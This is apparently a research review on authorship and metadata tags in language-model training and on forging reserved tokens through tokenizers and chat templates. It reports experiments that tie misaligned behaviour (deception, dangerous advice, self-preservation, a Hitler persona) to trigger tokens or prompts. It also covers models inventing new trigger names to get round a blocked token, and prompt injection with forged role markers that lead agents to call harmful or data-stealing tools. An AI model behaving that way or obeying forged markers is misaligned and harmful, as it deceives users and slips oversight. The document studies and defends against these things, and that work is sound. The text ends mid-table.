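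Readable headers also have some effect on models never trained on them. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, trained pairs of models on the same news articles, one with the URL, country and continent above each article and one without. They then asked questions whose answer depends on the country, such as which agency publishes the census, and gave the country only in a header. They counted the pairs of countries for which a model's preference shifted to the right answer for both. At 3 billion parameters, the rate was 24.1% for the model trained with headers and 21.4% for the one trained without them, so most of the effect came from the model's ordinary understanding of the words. At 1 billion parameters, the rates were 7.8% and 6.0%.

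### What this means for an authorship header

For authorship, the recipe would put a line such as "Author: human" or "Author: AI" above each document, leave that line out of the loss and finish with a cooldown. Most web pages lack reliable information about who wrote them, so many documents would need a third label. Gao and colleagues tried something similar by keeping only the most common web addresses, which covered 42% of the text, and writing "unknown" above everything else. The average score fell only from 56.7 to 56.4, so partial labelling may be good enough.

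A model that has always been told who wrote a text has had little reason to learn to infer this from the text itself. The grammar experiment suggests that, when the header is missing, such a model may guess badly from a short prompt. This probably doesn't prevent the danger described in the first section, that the model mistakes an excellent text for an AI's work. Its guesses improve as the text gets longer, and a proof good enough to cause that mistake is much longer than five tokens.

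The one experiment here that deals with authorship itself supports the same conclusion. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan and colleagues trained classifiers to identify which of 13 *Guardian* journalists wrote an article, using a model's internal activations at most 100 tokens into the text. This worked better for models trained with URLs or detailed topic labels than for an ordinary model, even though the header was empty during the test. The task was easy, and the classifiers may have relied partly on each journalist's usual subjects. But the result suggests that training with headers can make a model more sensitive to who is writing, at least once it has seen a paragraph or so.

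A developer who wants the model to recognize authors can put the label at the end of the document and count it towards the loss. Fan and colleagues tried this with other kinds of metadata, and the best kind matched ordinary training with 20% fewer tokens. But a label at the end can't influence how the model generates the text before it, so it would complement a header rather than replace it.

A cooldown makes the model usable without a header, but it also trains the model to infer the author. If the cooldown data contains both human and AI text, a prompt without a header brings back the original problem. A developer could run the cooldown only on documents known to be written by people, so that a missing header suggests a human author. None of these experiments tried that, and it would require the same accurate labels as the header.

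## Do reserved tags generalize as well as readable headers?

An authorship tag can generalize in several senses. It may help the model learn more from its training documents overall, its effect may carry over to topics that the tagged documents never covered, or the model may respond sensibly to a tag it has never seen, such as a byline with an unfamiliar name. A reserved tag could match a readable header in one of these senses and do worse in another.

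The cleanest test would be to train two models on the same documents with the same labels, using reserved tokens for one and ordinary words for the other. Three experiments come close, but none makes this comparison. Gao and colleagues varied the wording of their headers but never gave each source a reserved token. Fan and colleagues added reserved tokens but attached no labels to them. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) taught one model what a reserved token meant, but gave no equivalent training to the model that got the same name in ordinary text.

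### What the model learns overall

In Gao and colleagues' MeCo experiment, random strings such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0" worked as well as readable web addresses, with both averaging 56.7. Keeping only the ending of each address, such as "org", puts far more documents into each group, and the average was then 56.2.

A random string, like a reserved tag, gets its meaning entirely from the documents that follow it, although the tokenizer still splits the string into ordinary subwords and any user could type it. Reserved tags therefore seem likely to help a model learn about as much as readable headers do. An experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which one special token protected most of a model's memory for useful facts, also supports this.

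Giving every website a reserved tag would require a vocabulary entry for each one, though, whereas a developer can spell any number of random strings with the existing subwords. Only about 2% of the addresses in Gao and colleagues' data had more than 100 documents each, so most of the new entries would get very little training, like the tokens that Land and Bartolo searched for. A tag for human or AI authorship wouldn't have this problem, because it needs only two or three entries, each with a huge number of documents.

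Extra tokens can also help when they carry no label. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan and colleagues trained one model with five new tokens that contained no information about the document. It averaged 47.1 over nine tests, compared with 46.7 for ordinary training and 47.7 for training with full web addresses. Adding only the pair of reserved tokens that normally enclosed the metadata gave no improvement (46.7). The model had apparently learned to use the five empty tokens, and its attention to them varied with the quality of the document. If a reserved authorship tag slightly improves general ability, a developer can't assume that the label is the reason.

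### Tags that never appeared in training

A readable header consists of parts that the model has learned from other text, which is how the model in *CTRL* could interpret an invented CNN address. An untrained reserved token has no such parts, and neither does a random string that stands for a new website, so nothing in the string indicates whether the site is a quiz site or a cooking blog. Gao and colleagues didn't try unseen strings on the model they had trained with random ones, but it probably couldn't have responded to them usefully.

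Invented addresses raised the average score of the MeCo model, which was trained with readable headers, from 56.7 to 57.2. Each address was made up to suit its test, such as quizsmart.com for CommonsenseQA, without trying several and keeping the best. The same addresses raised an ordinarily trained model's score only from 55.7 to 55.8, so training with headers seems to make a model somewhat more responsive to new ones.

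Half a point is a small effect, and the results on individual tests make it less convincing. On three of the tests, the invented addresses had about the same effect whether or not the model had trained with headers. CommonsenseQA scores rose by 1.4 points in the MeCo model and 1.3 in the ordinary model, TruthfulQA scores rose by 1.6 and 1.9, and scores on an easy science test fell by 1.5 and 1.3.

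In the paper's introduction, Gao and colleagues report a larger gain of 6 points on common-sense questions and credit it to an invented address, factquizmaster.com. In their results table, however, the 6.2-point gain on CommonsenseQA came from factmonster.com, the real trivia site from the earlier comparison with 4chan. They made up factquizmaster.com for a different test, OpenBookQA, where the score rose by 0.4 points. The MeCo model may well have seen pages from factmonster.com in training, so the 6.2-point gain isn't evidence that it can handle new addresses. The evidence for that is mostly the half-point gain.

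Some of the response also comes from what any model learns about web addresses in training. When Gao and colleagues put Wikipedia's address in front of the prompt, even the ordinary model wrote less toxic text, although the MeCo model improved more.

Readable headers generalize modestly better for authorship. A developer could write "Author: retired structural engineer" and expect it to have some effect, even if no training documents had that label. With reserved tags, a model that has one set of tokens for the kind of author and another for the decade may handle a pair it has never seen together, but a new kind of author would need a new token and more training.

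### Carrying a tag over to new topics

The most detailed experiment on how far a reserved tag's effect spreads concerns bad behaviour rather than authorship. Training data often teaches a model something harmful along with something useful, and the harmful part can spread to other behaviour. For example, a model that learns to give reckless medical advice may also start to describe hostile goals when asked what it wants. O'Brien and colleagues tried to tie the harmful part to a new reserved token, so that it would appear only when the token was present.

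First, they had to give the token a meaning. They took a model with 120 billion parameters that had not yet learned to chat and trained it on 600 million tokens in a stage called midtraining, which comes between general pretraining and training as a chatbot. Half of the data was ordinary text that the model had seen before. The other half was synthetic documents about a special "quarantine" mode, always named with the new token. Most of these documents were transcripts of an AI system that gives dangerous advice, deceives people or helps criminals while in this mode, with comments explaining that the same system behaves well outside it.

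O'Brien and colleagues left the token out of the loss. A model trained to predict the token was markedly less safe, and they don't know why.

After midtraining, the researchers trained the model on 200,000 ordinary conversations, and then on 18,447 in which the assistant gives harmful medical, financial or extreme-sports advice. In this last step, every system prompt (the developer's instruction at the start of a conversation) contained the token. In some versions of the data, the assistant answered in German, capital letters, verse or Shakespearean English, to test whether harmless habits would spread even if harmful ones didn't.

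Finally, they tested the model without the token. They asked new questions about the same three kinds of advice, and ran six broader tests of misalignment, such as asking the model about its goals. For comparison, they gave another model the same harmful conversations with the same system prompts, but with the token's name spelled out in ordinary subwords and without the midtraining. These are the misalignment rates:

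| How the mode's name reached the model | With documents explaining the mode | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| One reserved token | 0.21 on advice, 0.17 on the broader tests | Not tested |
| Ordinary subwords | Not tested | 0.49 on advice, 0.41 on the broader tests |

The reserved token with its midtraining cut both rates by more than half. But the two models differ both in how the tag is tokenized and in whether they were midtrained on the documents, and testing either of the other two combinations could change the interpretation. If ordinary subwords had done just as well with the documents, the improvement would be due to the documents, not the token. O'Brien and colleagues included the spelled-out version to test whether the system prompts alone were enough. It answers that question, but it doesn't show that a reserved token works better than text.

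The experiment provides evidence of transfer. Some models' midtraining documents covered only deception and self-preservation, or only helping malicious users. These models also gave less harmful advice without the token, although their documents hadn't focused on risky advice. An authorship tag would need to transfer in a similar way, since developers can't provide labelled examples of every subject a model might later write about.

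Some of the effect didn't depend on what the documents were about. O'Brien and colleagues made three more sets of documents, in which the mode made an AI system talk about baking, made it talk about the Golden Gate Bridge, or changed nothing. Training on these still lowered misalignment rates by about 9 points on advice and 13 on the broader tests, compared with about 32 and 20 for the documents about unsafe behaviour. So on the broader tests, much of the benefit may come just from having a conspicuous marker in every harmful conversation, which the model can associate with the behaviour.

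The model often answered in German or Shakespearean English without the token, even though every training example of those styles had contained it. Putting the token back into the prompt sharply increased misalignment but made the styles only slightly more common. This selectiveness would be useful for authorship tags, because a developer would like the model to use facts it learned from AI-written documents when writing under the human tag, but not any aims it learned there. However, the model probably knew German already, and O'Brien and colleagues didn't test whether a newly learned skill would spread as easily.

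### How robust is the result?

The method worked well on the 120-billion-parameter model, which O'Brien and colleagues had used to tune their settings. It was not consistently effective on a 30-billion-parameter model. On a 550-billion-parameter model, it clearly reduced misalignment on the broader tests but made little difference to the harmful advice. The 30- and 550-billion-parameter models might do better with settings tuned for them.

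More documents didn't always help either. With 10 million tokens of documents, there was little effect. With 300 million, a newly trained model had rates of 0.26 on advice and 0.19 on the broader tests, but with 1.8 billion the rates rose again to 0.38 and 0.26. This may be because models find it hard to learn conditions and negations from documents. Every document describes an AI behaving badly and restricts this behaviour to the mode, and after enough repetition the model may learn the bad behaviour better than the restriction. A developer who tags AI-written text might face a similar problem, because the documents meant to confine AI-like writing to the tag also teach the model how AI systems write.

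O'Brien and colleagues also compared their token with inoculation prompting, a simpler method that uses readable text. In each harmful training conversation, the system prompt asks for dangerous advice, and the developer removes this instruction before the model is used. Because the instruction accounts for the harmful answers, training is less likely to make the model harmful in general. The method needs no midtraining, and the researchers used only 64 variants of one short instruction. Inoculation prompting suppressed harmful advice better than the token did, roughly matched it on the broader tests, and let the writing styles spread at least as well.

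The results were more mixed with reinforcement learning, in which the model produced its own answers and a judge program rewarded the dangerous ones. The token kept misalignment near zero in every run if the midtraining documents covered all three kinds of unsafe behaviour, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one run. But another model, midtrained on the same amount of similar data, did much worse than the first. When the researchers also rewarded the model for following formatting instructions, inoculation prompting worked better than the token.

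Overall, the readable prompt did slightly better and needed far fewer resources. But the prompt and the token differ in more than spelling. The prompt describes the harmful behaviour in words the model has understood since pretraining, whereas the token names a mode the model learned in midtraining. A header such as "Author: human" has the same advantage over a new token.

### Ordinary words that act like the token

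O'Brien and colleagues hoped that a new token would make a sharper boundary than words, because it has no prior associations. To test this, they added a short phrase to the plain system prompt "You are an AI assistant", leaving the token out:

| Added phrase | Harmful advice | Broader tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| "in sandbox mode" | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| "in simulation mode" | 0.43 | 0.33 |
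| "in quarantine mode" | 0.51 | 0.37 |

The word "quarantine" alone brought the rate of harmful advice back up to slightly above 0.49, the rate for the model that never had the midtraining. The phrases don't cause harmful advice by themselves, since the model gave no harmful answers to the advice questions with any of the four prompts before it trained on the harmful conversations.

After reinforcement learning, "quarantine" was among the most frequent answers when the researchers asked the models for an English synonym of the token, and the models called their own state "quarantined" without prompting. This is surprising because the model receives the token as a single id with no letters in it, and the researchers had banned the ordinary word "quarantine" from the midtraining documents. But the documents describe a controlled setting that keeps dangerous behaviour apart from normal use,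 and "quarantine" is a natural word for that. Giving a token a meaning also seems to connect it with other words for the same thing.

The size of the leak is less certain. All three phrases have the form "in … mode", which also occurred in the harmful training conversations. O'Brien and colleagues didn't test a neutral phrase such as "in holiday mode", so the form may account for some of the increase, but probably not all of it, since "quarantine" had a clearly larger effect than "sandbox".

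In the reinforcement learning experiment with formatting instructions, the format itself became a cue, so even without the token, the model gave more misaligned answers when test questions came with similar instructions. The models also largely ignored the word "not". None of the three tested behaved well throughout when told that they were not in the token's mode.

Blocking the token also has limits. When the researchers stopped the models from writing it during reinforcement learning, some models made up another name, such as "elcome mode", and gave dangerous advice under that name. Similarly, a model that can't write the AI authorship tag could still write "the following section was generated by an AI" and continue as it would after the tag.

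### Does flexibility make a tag easier to forge?

A model's ability to respond to new wording seems to be both the main attraction of readable headers and their main weakness. If "Author: retired structural engineer" works without training, then a phrase that a stranger happens to write might work too. On this argument, the same ability makes headers flexible and forgeable, so a developer who wants to make them harder to forge has to give up some flexibility.

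There is good evidence that behavior trained with one readable prompt can also appear with others. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Other system prompts then also led to misaligned answers, including the innocent "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompts had no such effect on a model trained on secure code.

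In another experiment, they trained ten copies of the model on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, under the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They then asked each copy for its name, in the distinctive answer format of those examples. In nine of the ten, the method largely suppressed the Hitler persona when there was no system prompt. These nine gave Hitler's name almost every time with the original prompt, and fairly often with the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some copies never gave it and others gave it up to 90% of the time, so a developer who tested only one copy could easily have missed the problem.

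A model can learn to link a behaviour to the subject of a text in the same way, without any tag. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make money quickly or what to do when bored on a road trip. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the questions were about the maritime industry, and 8.7% when they were about a fishing trip.

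But flexibility and forgeability don't always go together. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the Hitler experiment with a different prompt, about answering as "a well-known 20th-century person" might, the persona came back only under wording very close to the original. Both prompts were ordinary English sentences, so readability alone doesn't determine how closely a prompt must match the original wording to get the same behavior.

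The source of the training answers can also matter. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. When another model had written the answers, similar and even opposite prompts could also lead to misalignment. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, only the exact prompt did, and the misalignment rate under that prompt fell from about 22% to 12%. Using a model's own answers worked less well for one of the other models they tried. Still, the GPT-4.1 result shows that training can remove a response to similar wording while keeping the response to the exact prompt.

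The argument also treats the two kinds of tag too much alike, because a model that responds to similar text weakens a reserved tag more than a plain-text header. Anyone who knows a header can type it exactly, so responding to similar text as well mainly adds accidents and lucky guesses by people who don't know it. A reserved tag's protection depends on strangers being unable to insert the token's id, and it does little if they can get the same effect by typing "quarantine mode". In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, even a tokenizer that blocked the token perfectly would not have prevented any of the three leaks.

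An authorship tag might leak less than this. In the experiments on tags and prompts, the model saw few or no examples in which similar words appeared without the tagged behaviour. A collection of authorship-tagged documents would have many such examples. People write about AI, and AI systems write stories with human narrators and invented bylines, so the model could learn that a text's words about an author often don't match its tag. A developer can test whether this is enough with little effort, by replacing the tag with ordinary phrases of the same meaning, measuring how much the output changes, and then repeating the test with neutral phrases of the same form.

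## Can a user or a document insert a reserved tag, and what stops them?

In most current chat software, if someone types the text of a reserved tag into a message or a web page, the tokenizer converts it to the tag's real token id. Good fixes take little effort, but the most commonly recommended fix often fails.

### Why the default is unsafe

Serving software usually fills in the chat template as a single string, with the role markers written as ordinary text, and the tokenizer encodes the whole string in one call. The documentation for Google's Gemma models does this in an example that uses a knock-knock joke. The tokenizer therefore receives a marker from the template as exactly the same characters as a marker typed in a user's message.

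The tokenizer has to convert the template's markers into reserved ids, so it converts every copy it finds. Reserved tokens are normally added tokens, which developers add to a vocabulary alongside its subwords. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) explains that fast tokenizers keep added tokens in a separate table and check it before splitting any text into subwords. By default, an added token matches even in the middle of a word, according to Hugging Face's *Tokenizers documentation*.

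In *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, Willison (2024) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compared this to SQL injection. In that attack, someone types database commands into a web form and the site's database runs them. Web developers solved the problem by sending commands and data to the database separately, and the better fixes for tokenizers also separate commands from data.

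### One web page, several encodings

Suppose a developer has added a human-author tag to a model, written as `<|author_human|>` with the token id 50001. The developer's research tool retrieves a blog post that explains the labelling scheme and quotes the string.

With default settings, the tokenizer converts the string to 50001. The model then receives a real human-author tag halfway through the post, although the blogger only wanted to describe the tag.

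The usual advice is to turn on split_special_tokens, a setting in Hugging Face's software that is off by default. The tokenizer then splits a reserved tag into ordinary pieces such as "author", "human" and some punctuation. Willison gives an example from Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, where the string that marks the assistant's turn becomes the single token id 32001 by default and six ordinary ids with the setting on.

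However, the setting only affects added tokens that the developer registered as "special". If author_human is an added token but not registered as special, the tokenizer still outputs 50001, with no error message. This mistake is easy to make because, according to Hugging Face's *Utilities for Tokenizers*, the general function for adding tokens registers them as non-special by default.

| How the tokenizer encodes the blog post | Tag registered as special | Tag registered as non-special |
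|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 50001 | 50001 |
| split_special_tokens on | Ordinary subwords | 50001 |
| Table of added tokens removed | Ordinary subwords | Ordinary subwords |

The setting also makes the tokenizer split genuine tags as well as forged ones, so if the developer switches it on while encoding the finished prompt, the model gets no working tag. For the setting to be useful, the developer has to encode the blog post separately from the template.

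### How many tokenizers are exposed?

Yang and colleagues took the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub. They dropped 120 that had no chat template and 24 whose tokenizers would not load without running the publisher's own code, which left 256. They ran sample conversations through each model's template to find which reserved ids it adds. They then put the corresponding strings into a user message and checked whether the tokenizer converted them to any of those ids. They tried the strings alone, inside a sentence, repeated, surrounded by line breaks, and in different Unicode forms.

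All 256 tokenizers converted at least one such string by default. Willison had expected Hugging Face's chat-template function to handle the problem correctly, but wanted confirmation. Yang and colleagues also tested that function and found that reserved tags could be forged through it in 99.6% of the models. With split_special_tokens on, forgery still worked in 145 models (56.6%).

With the setting on, the share of models exposed varied widely by developer, from 84.7% of the 59 Qwen models to 72.2% of the 18 from DeepSeek and 20% of the 10 from Microsoft. None of the models from Meta, Google or OpenAI was exposed, though there were only 16 of these in total. The strings that got through most often were markers for tool calls, tool results and a model's reasoning.

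Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, ran a similar census of the 400 most-downloaded chat models whose tokenizers loaded without custom code. Many models share a tokenizer, so they grouped those that behaved identically into 67 configurations. In 33 of the 67, covering 255 of the 400 models, the setting left at least one tool or reasoning marker that a message could insert. The median was four such markers and the maximum was 19.

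The setting fails for 49% of configurations but 64% of models, because about eight models share each exposed configuration, while about four share each of the others. The 64% figure matters more to someone picking a popular model, and the 49% figure is closer to how often the people who set up tokenizers leave this gap.

Yang and colleagues counted models, so their 56.6% is comparable to the 64%. The remaining difference could come from the samples or the definitions. Yang and colleagues counted any kind of token, but only if the template itself writes it. Zhan and colleagues counted only tool and reasoning markers, and only when the message put an id in the prompt that would otherwise have been absent. They call their count a lower bound because an extra copy of a marker that the template already writes can also do harm.

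Neither audit included authorship tags, so the percentages don't measure the risk to a tag that a developer adds. The split_special_tokens setting protects such a tag if the developer registered it as special, even in a Qwen model. A non-special tag is exposed even in a Llama model, whose own markers have no such gap. The audits do show that developers very often register important tokens as non-special. They probably do this with tool markers because software can drop special tokens when it turns ids back into text, and a program needs the markers to find the tool calls. An authorship tag at the start of a prompt has no such use in the output, so there is little reason not to register it as special.

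The problem also occurs outside Hugging Face's own functions. Zhan and colleagues put six chat and tool markers into user messages and tool results on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. All six reached the model as reserved ids.

### Rejecting the text

OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, has a safer default. In the copy of its code that GeneNetwork hosts, the encoding function stops with an error if the text contains the surface string of a special token. The developer can change this with two settings:

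- allowed_special lists the strings that the function may convert into reserved ids, or permits all of them.
- disallowed_special lists the strings that cause an error. If the list is empty, the function encodes special strings as ordinary text, unless allowed_special permits them.

Stopping with an error is a sensible default because nobody can overlook it, but it also blocks harmless text. In *Disallowed special token found*, krzysztop describes working on a code project for learning about language models. A coding assistant refused to take the project's files as context because they quoted a model's special tokens. A forum reply said this was a deliberate guardrail against prompt injection. If the research tool also stopped with an error, any website could keep it from reading a page by including the tag's string in the text.

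An empty disallowed_special list avoids this. PyTorch's training library torchtune leaves both the allowed and disallowed lists empty, so the tokenizer encodes every special string as regular text. An interface documented in *Enum Special* offers the same choice for special tokens, under the names "Tokenize" and "Plaintext". Zhan and colleagues warn that tiktoken's setting, like Hugging Face's, doesn't cover added tokens declared non-special.

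### Deleting or escaping the strings

A developer can also filter the text before tokenizing it. Yang and colleagues tested three such filters. Stripping deletes the strings that spell reserved tags from messages, masking replaces them with a placeholder, and escaping swaps their characters for similar-looking ones that the tokenizer doesn't match.

They tested the defences on 16,415 altered copies of the strings, with changes such as different capitalization, extra spaces, invisible characters and full-width letters. With no defence, 27.3% of the copies still produced a reserved id. A likely reason is that some tokenizers standardize characters before they look for added tokens. Turning on split_special_tokens lowered the share to 5.1%, but it was 18.3% on one Qwen model. The filters blocked all the altered copies.

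That is a good result, but a filter blocks only the strings on its list. If a developer wrote the list for role markers, the filter won't block a new authorship tag until somebody adds it. A list built from the template can also miss tags. If the research tool always sets the human tag, the AI tag never appears in its template, but a web page could still contain it. A filter that deletes strings should also check its own output, since the text on either side of a deletion can join to form another tag.

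Borrowing an existing escaping function is riskier. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (Rashidi, 2026) examines Handlebars, a program that developers use to fill in templates for web pages and prompts. By default, Handlebars rewrites characters that have a meaning in HTML, the language of web pages, including angle brackets but not square brackets, colons or the hash signs of Markdown headings. It changed all the markers in three formats built from angle brackets, but left two of the six markers in the older Llama 2 format intact because they use square brackets. Whether an authorship tag is protected would therefore depend on whether the developer happened to write it in angle brackets. HTML escaping also changes quotation marks, apostrophes and equals signs, so it alters a lot of ordinary prose and code to block a few rare strings.

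### An encoder that can't produce the tag

A stronger repair is to encode messages with a tokenizer that has no way of producing reserved ids. Let V be the vocabulary, C the set of reserved ids in V, and E(t) the set of ids that an encoder produces for a text t. Yang and colleagues call the channel from text to ids unforgeable if

E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every text t that an attacker could choose.

The symbol ∩ stands for what two sets have in common and ∅ for the empty set, so the rule is that no text from outside may ever produce a reserved id. A standard tokenizer breaks this rule in the most obvious case, when the outside text contains the tag's own string and the tokenizer converts it to the reserved id. Hiding the string wouldn't help much with an open model, because its tokenizer files are public.

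Yang and colleagues' method, nameless tokenization, achieves the guarantee in five steps:

1. Make a copy of the tokenizer.
2. Empty the copy's table of added tokens, and remove the step that automatically inserts markers at the start or end of a text. The copy becomes the content encoder.
3. Fill in the chat template with a placeholder where each message belongs.
4. Find the reserved strings in the result, which must have come from the template, and write their ids directly.
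5. Put the messages in place of the placeholders and encode everything between the reserved ids with the content encoder.

The reserved tokens keep their ids and learned vectors, but the content encoder no longer maps any string to them. In the example, it splits the blog post's author_human string into ordinary subwords, while the developer's own tag at the start of the prompt becomes id 50001.

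A developer can verify that no text produces an authorship tag without testing every text, because the content encoder can only output the ids of its subwords. The developer only has to check that the tags' ids are not on that finite list. If the subword ids run from 0 to 49,999 and the tags are 50,000 and 50,001, no text can produce a tag. In Yang and colleagues' test of altered strings, nameless tokenization let none through, as this separation of ids guarantees.

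The comparison is still worth making because some tokenizers fail it. Zhan and colleagues found that Kimi-K2, a large Chinese model, has five tool markers in its base vocabulary, so emptying the table of added tokens wouldn't remove them. For these cases, they wrote an encoder that finds the shortest way to divide a text into vocabulary entries without using a reserved one. This is always possible because any text is a sequence of bytes, and the vocabulary has an entry for each of the 256 possible bytes. A developer who reuses a spare entry as an authorship tag should check whether it is in the base vocabulary or the table of added tokens.

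### The idea is older than the audits

Google's 2019 notebook *sentencepiece python module example* shows two ways to add a special token. Typing a "user defined symbol" produces its token, while a "control symbol" only reserves an id. In the notebook, a separator token registered as a control symbol has the id 3, but typing its string produces four ordinary pieces. Google recommends control symbols for production so that users can't change a model's behaviour by typing them.

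Mistral AI's *Control Tokens* explains that the company's first tokenizer wrote instruction markers as ordinary text, which any user could imitate. Since the second version, the template has inserted the markers' ids directly, and the tokenizer has encoded each message separately. The markers' written forms exist only for people to read.

Yet Yang and colleagues used a Mistral model, Ministral-3-8B, as one of the five in their experiments, and standard tokenization converted its markers' strings into reserved ids. Presumably they used the tokenizer files from the public hub and not Mistral's own software. The program that encodes the text provides the protection, so whether a model is protected can depend on which program is used.

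### Encoding trusted and untrusted text separately

Zhan and colleagues propose a similar fix, which they call a source-aware encoder. The developer labels the parts of the prompt that come from outside, such as tool results. A copy of the standard tokenizer without special-token matching encodes those parts, and the standard tokenizer encodes the rest.

They describe two shortcuts that seem to work but don't. Switching on split_special_tokens for the untrusted part still leaves the non-special tokens whole. Calling the subword algorithm directly avoids the matching but also skips the steps that prepare text for splitting, so it drops leading spaces, loses some accents and returns nothing for emoji. A developer who tested it only on the reserved strings wouldn't notice these errors, because those strings consist of plain characters.

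Encoding the template and the message separately can change the tokens slightly where the two meet. If the template ends with a line break and the message begins with one, a tokenizer that sees both together may use a single token for the pair, while separate calls produce two. Zhan and colleagues found that this added at most one token per prompt on two models. Yang and colleagues avoid it by joining the template and message text before encoding, and their method produced exactly the standard tokens on every harmless prompt they tested. Their method is therefore safer for a model already in use, though one extra token is unlikely to matter.

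Both methods also prevent developers from setting a tag by typing it into a message. For the research tool to label each retrieved document by its author, for example, the template needs a place for those tags, or the program has to insert their token ids itself.

This protection has practically no effect on ordinary text. On three models, the source-aware encoder changed no tokens in 545 harmless tool outputs from one collection of agent tasks or in 17 from another. Zhan and colleagues also had an AI agent do 57 harmless tasks three times with each encoding. It completed 69.0% with the protection and 64.9% without, a difference well within random variation. The unchanged tokens are better evidence, because the agent test was too small to reliably detect a change of less than about 14 percentage points.

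### What happens to text that quotes a tag

The methods differ more on documents that discuss the tags, such as a guide to chat templates. Yang and colleagues built a test of 200 items, each with a block of text containing the model's own reserved strings. The model had to copy the block exactly, name the first marker in it, count the markers, or rewrite the block with every marker blacked out. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five models:

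| Treatment of the message | Copy | Name the first | Count | Black out | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tokenization | 6.8 | 20.0 | 6.4 | 0.8 | 8.5 |
| Stripping | 0.0 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| Masking | 0.0 | 9.2 | 32.8 | 50.0 | 23.0 |
| Escaping | 0.0 | 9.2 | 39.6 | 47.6 | 24.1 |
| Nameless tokenization | 74.0 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 41.6 | 59.9 |

The filters scored between 2.2% and 24.1% overall, compared with 59.9% for nameless tokenization. A model can't reliably copy a marker that has been filtered, because the original characters never reach it. Standard tokenization, the unprotected default, also does badly at copying, since a model that copies a marker may produce the real reserved token and end its own turn. This makes it a poor choice even for developers who don't worry about forgery.

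Masking and escaping did somewhat better than nameless tokenization at blacking out the markers. Only 42.8% of the counts were right under nameless tokenization, perhaps because counting is hard for models however the text is encoded. The blocks were synthetic, and Yang and colleagues don't claim to know how often real users send such text. On three ordinary tasks with no reserved strings in the messages, accuracy was between 88.6% and 89.1% under every treatment. A filter would probably be enough for a recipe assistant, but its effects would show up regularly in a coding assistant.

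A tool that studies AI-written text would have the same problem as the coding assistant. Its users might ask why a passage carries a certain tag, or give it documents about authorship labelling, and a filter would remove the tags they were asking about.

### Who can still set the tag

The guarantee covers only the conversion of text to token ids. It doesn't affect a stranger's ordinary words, even ones that look like the tag, and several parties can still insert the real tag.

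A caller can insert a reserved tag if the service accepts token ids in place of text. Many serving programs do, and Zhan and colleagues sent their own test prompts to vLLM as token ids. A developer who wants to protect an authorship tag has to refuse ids from outside or check them against C. The same check is useful wherever a second program rebuilds the prompt, such as when it loads an old conversation from a database, because a single tokenizer call with default settings can let reserved tags in again.

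Whoever writes the template can also set the tag, because nameless tokenization accepts every reserved string in the template. Templates come with the tokenizer files of open models, so a developer who downloads someone else's copy of a model should read its template.

Anyone who runs the model's weights can put any id in front of any text. They can also easily bypass the id by replacing the learned vector at the marker's position, as Zhan and colleagues did in one experiment. For an open model, a reserved tag can therefore protect an honest operator from users and web pages, but it can't show the public which tag an operator chose.

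The model can also produce a reserved token. Carlini's *Little Bobby ‹|endoftext|›* (2023) reports that OpenAI's hosted GPT-4 ignored the end-of-text string when a user typed it. But when a harmless programming request led the model to write the token itself, it treated the document as finished and began an unrelated answer about obesity. Carlini guessed that the chat software stopped at the end-of-conversation token but not at the end-of-text token. Blocking reserved tokens during generation prevents this.

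### What hosted services document

Customers of a hosted model usually send text, which the provider's tokenizer converts without showing them the result. Providers have published little about this step. In older documentation for its hosted OpenAI models, Microsoft explains that OpenAI trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on special tokens that separate the parts of a prompt, and shows the format with these markers written out. A user in the forum thread *What are the custom special tokens in tiktoken/token libraries?* reports that OpenAI's services don't convert special strings for callers, except for the end-of-text string on the older completions service, and that customers can't add their own tokens. The token counts in the thread fit this report, but a user's forum post doesn't commit OpenAI to this behavior.

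If the post is right, customers can't forge OpenAI's reserved tokens by typing them, with that one exception, but they can't create a reserved authorship tag either. The provider would have to train one and offer it as a setting outside the message text. Otherwise, customers have to use a plain-text header or run an open model themselves.

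## Does text that only looks like a reserved tag still work?

A model may still respond to a forged tag when the tokenizer blocks the reserved id and encodes the tag's characters as ordinary subwords. How often this happens varies widely between experiments. In one experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, forged text worked in 98.2% of cases with the reserved ids and 39.7% without them. In another on the same model, the rates were 100% and 99.7%. Both experiments used role markers, not authorship tags.

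### The same characters, encoded two ways

Zhan and colleagues used InjecAgent, a benchmark for AI agents (models that can call software tools). Each case gives the agent a user's request and a simulated tool result containing a planted instruction to call a different tool. In the "direct harm" cases that tool does something harmful, and in the "data stealing" cases it sends the user's data to somebody else. The attack succeeds if the agent calls that tool in its next response.

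The researchers surrounded the planted instruction with forged role markers. These appear to end the tool result, open a system message with the attacker's instruction, and return to the user. They compared four versions of each case:

- **Reserved:** the forged markers reach the model as reserved ids.
- **Split:** the same characters reach it as ordinary subwords.
- **Matched:** the markers keep their reserved ids, but the researchers cut ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result into smaller pieces, until the prompt has exactly as many tokens as the split version.
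- **Plain text:** there are no markers, only role labels in ordinary words, such as "System:".

The matched version is needed because splitting a marker does two things at once. It removes the reserved id, and it adds between 7 and 33 tokens to the prompt, which could change the model's behaviour on its own. Zhan and colleagues therefore define the identity gap as

identity gap = success rate when matched − success rate when split

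Both versions decode to exactly the same text and have the same number of tokens, so the gap measures what the reserved ids add. These are the results for direct harm:

| Model | Reserved | Matched | Split | Plain text | Identity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
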